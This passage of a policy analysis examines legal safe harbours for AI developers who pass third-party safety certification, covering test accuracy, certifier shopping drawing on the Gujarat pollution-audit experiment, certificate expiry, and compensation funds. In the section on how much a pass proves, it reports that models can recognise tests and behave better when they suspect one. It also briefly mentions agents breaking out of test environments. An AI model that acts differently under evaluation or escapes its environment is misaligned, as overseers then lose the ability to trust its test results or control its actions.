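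A safe harbour could reduce damages rather than eliminate them, but the reduction would have to be small to preserve developers' incentive to take precautions beyond the standard. Suppose a certified developer could prevent $4 million of harm by spending $3 million on a precaution that the standard omits. If it had to pay for all the harm, it would take the precaution. It would still do so with a 20% discount on damages, because the precaution would save it $3.2 million, but not with a 50% discount, because the saving would be only $2 million. However, few developers would go through a demanding certification for a 20% discount alone.

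A legislature could instead limit the defence to decisions the certifier had made. Geistfeld (2023) argues that one principle explains how courts treat regulatory violations, compliance and federal pre-emption: what matters is whether the regulation rests on a policy decision relevant to the claim. If a certifier had considered a particular safeguard against chemical weapons and decided it was not worth the cost, a court would have a reason to respect that decision. If the certifier had tested only for weapons, the court would have no such reason in a case about a teenager and a chatbot. Developers might still volunteer in return for this narrower defence, but it would give them less certainty because lawyers would argue about what the certifier had considered.

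### How much a pass proves

Suppose 50 of 1,000 new models are dangerous, and a test catches 80% of the dangerous ones with no false alarms. Ten dangerous models pass along with the 950 safe ones, so about 1% of the models that pass are dangerous. If the test catches only 40% of the dangerous models, 30 of them pass, and the share rises to about 3%.

A pass is useful evidence, since it cuts the chance that a model is dangerous from 5% to 1% or 3%, depending on the test. But a court hearing a case also knows that the model has hurt someone. Suppose that a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing a disaster and a safe one has a 0.01% chance. With the better test, the 10 dangerous models that passed would cause one disaster on average, and the 950 safe ones would cause about 0.1. So if a certified model causes a disaster, there is about a 90% chance that it was a dangerous model the test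 missed, even though 99% of the models that passed were safe.

A developer that relied on a good test and had no other reason to worry would probably win a negligence case without a safe harbour. The safe harbour matters more to a developer that had other warnings, such as an engineer's report or user complaints, and released or kept selling the model anyway.

Nobody knows what share of dangerous frontier models the current tests would catch. One reason for doubt is that models can often tell a test from ordinary use. In some developers' published safety assessments, a model wrote in its reasoning that a scenario looked like a test. In some experiments, models behaved worse when researchers made them less likely to suspect a test. A test that would otherwise catch 80% of dangerous models would catch only 40% if half of the models in that 80% recognised it and behaved well. The share of dangerous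 models that passed would then rise from 20% to 60%.

Evaluations also contain ordinary mistakes. Reviewers of widely used benchmarks have found errors in answer keys and scoring programs that reject correct solutions. An evaluator can also underestimate a model by giving it poor instructions, too few tools or too little time. Such mistakes make a model look less capable than it is. This is more serious on a test for dangerous abilities, where it can let a dangerous model pass.

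Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors choose their own measures and criteria instead of checking the ones a company prefers, and that they protect the criteria against gaming. This should catch more of the dangerous models, but no test will catch all of them.

**Losing protection for concealment or recklessness.** The usual reply to the concern that tests miss dangers is that a dishonest developer should not benefit when they do. Ball's plan and the SAFETY Act both withdraw protection from companies that deceive the people who approve them. Honest developers give up little under this condition, so most would probably still volunteer for testing.

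The condition would also make the protection less valuable to developers. Victims cannot prove concealment without seeing the developer's records, so judges would have to allow some discovery before dismissing a case. Developers want to avoid the expense of a long lawsuit as well as the damages.

A rule that removes protection only when a developer conceals a danger would miss developers that never looked for one. A legislature could narrow this gap by requiring the developer to give its certifier every relevant test result, incident report and internal warning. If the developer left out something important, it would lose its protection for any related harm, whether or not anyone could prove that it meant to deceive. Developers would then need to keep careful records, and some might worry about losing protection through an honest mistake.

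### Certifiers who depend on the developers they certify

A developer that chooses and pays its certifier can look for a lenient one. Even if every certifier is honest, the freedom to shop around weakens the test. Suppose a developer can take its model to three certifiers, each of which catches 80% of dangerous models, and keep any failures secret. If the certifiers' mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous model has a 49% chance of passing at least one of the three tests. About 2.5% of certified models would be dangerous, compared with 1% if each model were tested only once. In practice, certifiers would often miss the same things, so trying again would help the developer less. But the developer would have more to gain from finding the least careful certifier.

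The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants with high pollution potential there have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year and send their measurements to the state regulator. As safeguards, the rules limited auditors to three consecutive years at the same plant and each audit team to 15 plants a year, and they let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports.

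*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a third-party audit system that worked badly. Some auditors sold reports for 10,000 to 15,000 rupees, and plants reported paying about 24,000 on average. Proper measurements would usually have cost more than that, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

The researchers worked with the regulator to run an experiment in 2009 and 2010 on 473 plants. About half kept the existing system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

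1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit.
3. They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, they paid the more accurate auditors more, with fees ranging from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

They also repeated some measurements at plants under the old system, without warning the auditors there. In 29% of those audits, the auditor had reported a reading below the legal limit when the true reading was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they would attract less attention than suspiciously low ones. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it was not.

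Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from better auditors. Pollution also fell. Six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants under the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower (a standard deviation measures the normal variation in pollution). The dirtiest plants cut their emissions the most, which fits the regulator's practice of saving its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

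Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support each other. If a plant can still choose its auditor, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone rechecks their work. A randomly assigned auditor may still skip the measurements if the fee is too low. The researchers also found some evidence that paying for accuracy helped in the second year, though this evidence did not come from the random assignment itself.

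The results suggest that rotation and the threat of a ban are not enough to keep certifiers honest, because Gujarat had both. The FRONTIER Act would rely heavily on the threat of losing a licence, and both it and California's SB 813 let developers choose who assesses them.

AI tests are harder to check by repetition than pollution audits. An engineer can return to the same chimney and measure the same gas. A second laboratory could also repeat a fixed set of attacks on the same version of a model, but much of the testing depends on how skilfully people look for new weaknesses. Two competent teams might honestly find different weaknesses, so paying testers according to how closely their results agree could discourage the more inventive team.

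Random assignment also works better with more certifiers. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If only three organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons, a developer will soon know all of them, and each will also be working for the developer's competitors. A developer might reasonably object to sharing its secrets with a certifier it didn't choose. Letting it reject one assigned certifier for a stated conflict of interest would partly address this concern without letting it pick its own.

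Plants submitted audits at similar rates under both systems, so random assignment did not obviously discourage them from submitting. But the law allowed the regulator to close a plant that failed to submit an audit, whereas a developer could leave a voluntary scheme.

Gujarat's experience shows how hard it is to put all the parts in place. According to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), the regulator's leaders approved the changes in 2012, but random assignment and fixed fees began only in January 2015, after a court agreed. By 2019 the regulator still had not started sending people to repeat the measurements. Officials did not explain why, but 3ie suggests that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, could be responsible. The pollution boards of Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied the new system and did not adopt it.

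Less ambitious remedies may be easier to maintain. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, waiting periods before staff move between auditors and developers, and a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises auditors of American public companies. A legislature could also require developers to disclose every attempt at certification, including failures, which would cost almost nothing and remove most of the benefit of secretly trying several certifiers.

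### Certificates for models that have changed

A certificate describes a model as it was when tested. The developer may then retrain it, connect it to new tools or loosen its safeguards, and users may find ways around its refusals. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

Under one proposal, auditors would list the assumptions behind each finding, and the finding would lapse automatically when an important assumption stopped being true. Auditors would review slow-changing matters, such as a company's governance, at regular intervals. They would do extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change quickly.

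Legal protection could follow the same rule and expire at each major change to the model. Developers already test most major releases, so the main burden on them would be delay. In an earlier example, a delayed release cost a developer $3 million in sales, more than the $2 million cost of the test. Most developers would probably accept expiry if certifiers worked quickly, but not if every release had to wait months for a new certificate.

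It is harder to decide what counts as a major change. If the rule applies to each update separately, a developer can split a large change into many small ones. It would be better to compare the current model with the version the certifier tested. For a model with published weights, the protection should cover only the version the developer released, because the certifier has not seen other people's changes to it.

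A strict rule could also make models less safe. If fixing a flaw in a certified model counted as a major change, a developer that made the fix would lose its protection until it had a new certificate, so its lawyers might advise it to leave the flaw alone. The legislature could let the old protection continue for a short period, such as 60 days, after an urgent safety fix, but someone would have to check that developers did not describe ordinary upgrades as safety fixes.

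Ending certificates whenever a model changes would not be enough if the standard became outdated. A standard written before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face might have barely covered whether agents could leave a test. A developer whose model had not changed could still hold a valid certificate, even though the certifier had never considered a danger that was now widely known. Certificates therefore also need a fixed end date, and certifiers need the power to suspend them when serious new evidence appears. After a suspension, the developer should have a short period to respond before losing protection for new injuries.

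### Lost compensation and lost information

If a developer can use a certificate to defeat a victim's claim, the victim bears the loss. The California Senate Judiciary Committee raised this objection to SB 813. Better tests would not fully solve the problem, because some certified models would still hurt people.

Even victims who win in court may not be fully compensated, since money cannot make up for a death or a severe injury. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation*, an economics paper on risks that victims can partly avoid, shows that negligence law alone works poorly in such cases and concludes that the best policy may combine safety rules with liability. This supports adding compulsory tests to existing liability, but not replacing liability with tests.

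Relief that blocks lawsuits can also keep information from the public. Lawsuits can uncover documents that regulators never asked for, as happened with Ford's crash tests in the Pinto case. Minnesota's lawsuit against the tobacco industry, settled in 1998, made millions of pages of internal company documents public. People learned from them how the companies had researched and discussed the dangers of smoking.

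A defence that ended cases before discovery would remove the chance to learn why a certifier had missed a danger, which other certifiers would need to know to improve their tests. That chance is already small, because most lawsuits settle early or their documents stay confidential. *Product Liability and Innovation* (National Academies, 1994) describes tort law as a possible additional way to enforce safety standards. For AI, tort law would be a check on certifiers as well as developers.

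A legislature could require developers to publish what the certifier tested, what it found and what it did not examine. But a detailed description of a weakness could help attackers and reveal trade secrets. Certifiers could delay or withhold dangerous details, though developers would want them to withhold more than necessary.

A complete defence removes most of a developer's fear that victims will use published test results in court, so publication should be one of the easier conditions to attach to it. Publication is harder to combine with a rebuttable presumption, because a bad result would help victims overcome the presumption, and some developers might then decide not to take part in testing.

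Accidents would still need to be investigated even if test results were published. American air crash investigators publish an official report on what went wrong, but nobody can use that report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. A similar body for AI could examine serious accidents involving certified models, even when victims could not sue. It would need legal power to demand records, because a developer protected from lawsuits would have little reason to hand them over.

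Compulsory insurance does not help victims whose claims the law has abolished, because an insurer pays victims only if its customer is liable. It works better with a liability cap like the SAFETY Act's, which leaves the seller liable up to the amount of insurance it must carry.

Insurance could also give developers a reason to choose stricter certifiers. If a dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing $500 million of harm, the expected harm is about $0.5 million for a model that has passed the 80% test and about $1.5 million for one that has passed the 40% test. An insurer that knew the difference would charge about $1 million less for the model with the stricter certifier. But insurers would first have to learn how accurate each certifier was. Developers would probably accept the premium in return for a low cap, but they would have no reason to volunteer if the cap were higher than anything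 they expected to owe.

### What a fair offer would cost the developer

A compensation fund could pay victims directly, without requiring them to prove that the developer had been careless. Certified developers would contribute to it in exchange for protection from lawsuits. Whether they would still volunteer depends on how much the fund costs compared with the lawsuits it replaces.

In the earlier example with an undetectable danger, testing for the flaw and fixing it cost the developer $8 million on average, while not testing exposed it to up to $10 million in damages for the flaw. If taking part in testing also protected the developer from the $2 million in damages for the undetectable danger, it took part when victims of the flaw won more than 60% of the time.

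If Ball's figures are right, victims receive half of tort payouts and 85% of payouts under the vaccine scheme. Victims of the undetectable danger would then get only $1 million of the developer's $2 million. A fund as efficient as the vaccine scheme could give them the same $1 million for about $1.2 million, which would save the developer $0.8 million.

A compensation fund like the one for vaccine injuries may work less well for AI, because deciding whether a model caused someone's loss could be much harder than deciding whether a vaccine did. If every developer contributed the same amount, the fund would also give them no reason to be careful, so careless developers would need to pay more.

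Assigning testers at random would raise the cost. In Gujarat, the fixed fee was almost twice what plants had been paying. At the same ratio, the $2 million test would cost $3.75 million.

| What the developer must accept for protection | Its average cost if it joins | How often victims of the flaw must win before it joins |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and fixing only | $8m | More than 60% of the time |
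| A compensation fund as well | $9.2m | More than 72% |
| A randomly assigned, better-paid tester as well | $9.75m | More than 77.5% |
| The fund and the assigned tester as well | $10.9m | It never joins |

In the last row, the developer would be better off hiring its own tester, fixing the flaw and staying liable for the undetectable danger, at a total cost of $10 million.

In this example, which uses invented figures, the assigned tester looks like a waste of money because the cheaper test is already perfect. In practice, a test that costs $1.75 million more could catch many more dangerous models. But the developer compares its own costs, and most of the benefit of a better test goes to other people.

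A legislature that wanted both safeguards could pay the extra testing cost itself, which would bring the developer's cost back to $9.2 million. It could also offer broader protection from lawsuits, but then more victims would lose their claims or the fund would have to grow. Or it could make the tests compulsory, as Gujarat did for its plants, and then it would not need to offer developers protection to get them to take part.
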